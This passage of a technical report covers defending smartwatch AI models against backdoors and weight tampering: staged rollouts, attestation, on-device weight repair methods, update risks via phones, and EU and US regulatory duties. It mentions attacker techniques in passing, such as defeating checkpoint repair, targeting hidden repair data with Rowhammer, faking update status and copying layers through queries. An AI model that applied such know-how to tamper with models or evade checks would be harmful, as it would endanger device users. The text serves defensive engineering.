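A rushed replacement can do more harm than the attack. Suppose version 8 crashes on one watch in 1,000. A trial on 100 watches would miss this about 90% of the time, while a trial on 3,000 would reveal it with a probability of about 95%:

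1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The maker can therefore release the update to a few thousand watches first, check for crashes and unusual answers, and then expand the release. But the other watches still have the backdoor during the trial. If the fallback is safe enough, the maker can first tell every watch to switch to it, then release version 8 in stages. This command also needs a signature and replay protection, or an attacker could use it to disable every watch.

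The status tracker shows which watches have the update, but compromised software can report "version 8" while running version 7. The maker should therefore rely on a new attestation instead of the tracker. The verifier also has to stop accepting version 7's reference value.

Moran and colleagues name several causes of delay in their architecture, including recertification, long supply chains and the need for users' consent. They give no field data on how long devices take to update. A maker can measure this for its own products with the status tracker, but should separately count watches that have stopped reporting, since it can't know what they are running.

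### Repairing weights on the device

If the only damage is a few flipped bits in memory, the watch can reload the model from its signed file. Some researchers have tried to repair the weights without a full reload, mainly to protect against memory faults.

Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, use the relationship between a layer's inputs, weights and outputs. If a device has enough known inputs with their correct outputs, it can calculate the weights. Take a layer that computes

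*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

with weights 3 and 2. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), the correct outputs are 5 and 7. If an attacker changes the first weight to 9, the outputs become 11 and 13, which reveals the damage. The device then solves

*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 5

*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 7

and gets 3 and 2 again. A thief can use the same algebra to copy a linear layer through queries, so anyone who can read the stored inputs and outputs may be able to work out the weights.

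To save storage, MILR generates its test inputs from a short random seed and stores inputs and outputs only at certain points in the network, called checkpoints. To repair a layer between two checkpoints, it calculates forward from the first and backward from the second. This fails if two layers between the same checkpoints are damaged, and an attacker who knows where the checkpoints are could deliberately cause such damage. The researchers simulated flipped bits, altered weights and whole layers of random values in three image networks, and report that the repaired networks could operate normally.

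The storage savings are smaller for fully connected layers. A layer with *N* inputs and *P* outputs has *NP* weights, and calculating them takes at least *N* test inputs with *P* outputs each, or *NP* known values. If the network processes one picture at a time, the device has to store nearly all of these values, which takes about as much space as a spare copy of the weights. MILR records the values it treats as correct when the network first starts on the device, so if someone has already altered the model by then, a later repair would restore the altered weights.

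*BitFlipScope* (2025) describes LM-Fix, an earlier system for language models. LM-Fix runs a fixed test input, compares the result with a stored reference, and traces any difference to a layer and then to particular rows and columns. It then calculates the correct weights from redundant data stored in advance. *BitFlipScope* aims to locate and repair flipped bits without retraining or such preparation.

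*SANAI* (2026) hides repair data inside the model's own weights, so it needs no extra memory, and only someone with the right key can use the data. On a small image network, it protected the layers that held the most important 1% of the weights. These layers made up 24.8% of the model. The paper reports a score of 95.0%, presumably accuracy, with 6% of the bits flipped. But it assumes that errors affect only the protected layers and leave the weights that carry the repair data intact. Random faults may also occur outside the protected layers, and a Rowhammer attacker may be able to target the weights that carry the repair data.

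*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) describes how to train a network so that the device can estimate damaged values from the undamaged ones. Ma and Bloom developed the method for radiation faults in spacecraft electronics and tested it on six numerical prediction tasks. The repair reduced the remaining excess error by only about 23%, and the method needs a separate mechanism to detect which values are damaged.

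Reloading seems better than any of these methods for a watch with a verified model file in storage. It restores every weight exactly and removes any branch added by an attack such as DeepPayload. Repairing the original weights would leave that branch in place. On-device repair makes more sense when reloading would interrupt a critical function for too long, or when the device has no intact file.

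### Low batteries, paired phones and partial updates

Moran and colleagues warn in their update architecture that receiving an update by radio and writing it to storage both take a lot of energy. They were considering much smaller files, from a few kilobytes for simple devices to several megabytes for those that run Linux. A 250 MB model would take about 33 minutes to download over an assumed Bluetooth connection of 1 megabit a second. A watch might reasonably wait until it is charging to download a replacement, but it should switch to the fallback immediately if the current model is dangerous.

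Makers often save time and energy by sending only the differences between two versions of a model. The watch then needs an intact copy of the old version, and the manifest must include that version's hash so the watch can check its copy. If someone has altered the stored model, this check will fail, so the maker must also provide the complete file.

Many watches receive updates through a phone, which may contain malware. If the watch checks the developer's signature, the phone can delay or block an update but can't alter it unnoticed. If the companion app checks the signature instead and the watch accepts whatever the app sends, an attacker who controls the phone can install any model. Microcontrollers can also check signatures, since secure boot is practical on them. However, Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that Huckelberry and colleagues list model updates among microcontrollers' weak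 points.

### Duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix is available. An attack that alters models on customers' watches through a software flaw would probably qualify. Copying a model from one's own watch probably would not, because the Act defines active exploitation as taking place without the system owner's permission.

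The Act's main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and where applicable the product must install them automatically unless the user opts out. Products must also protect data, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised. This requirement doesn't name AI models, but it should cover them because their weights are data. It protects users against tampering, but gives developers little help against a user who alters their own device. The Act classes health-monitoring wearables as "important" products, which face stricter assessment rules, but it doesn't apply to wearables already covered by EU medical-device law.

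Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, which would include a fixed pulse rule. Article 15 doesn't apply to a simple step counter, because that isn't a high-risk system. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

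In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions for connected medical devices since March 2023. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and must provide updates on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. Section 524B covers software generally and doesn't mention AI models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to comply in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in June 2025. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists threats to models, including theft and data poisoning.

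A new model may also need FDA review, because different weights can change how well a device works. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes to the model, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. If the plan for the heart monitor covered retraining to correct missed rhythms, the maker could release version 8 as soon as it passed the agreed tests. Otherwise the maker might need a new review first, and patients would rely on the fallback for longer.
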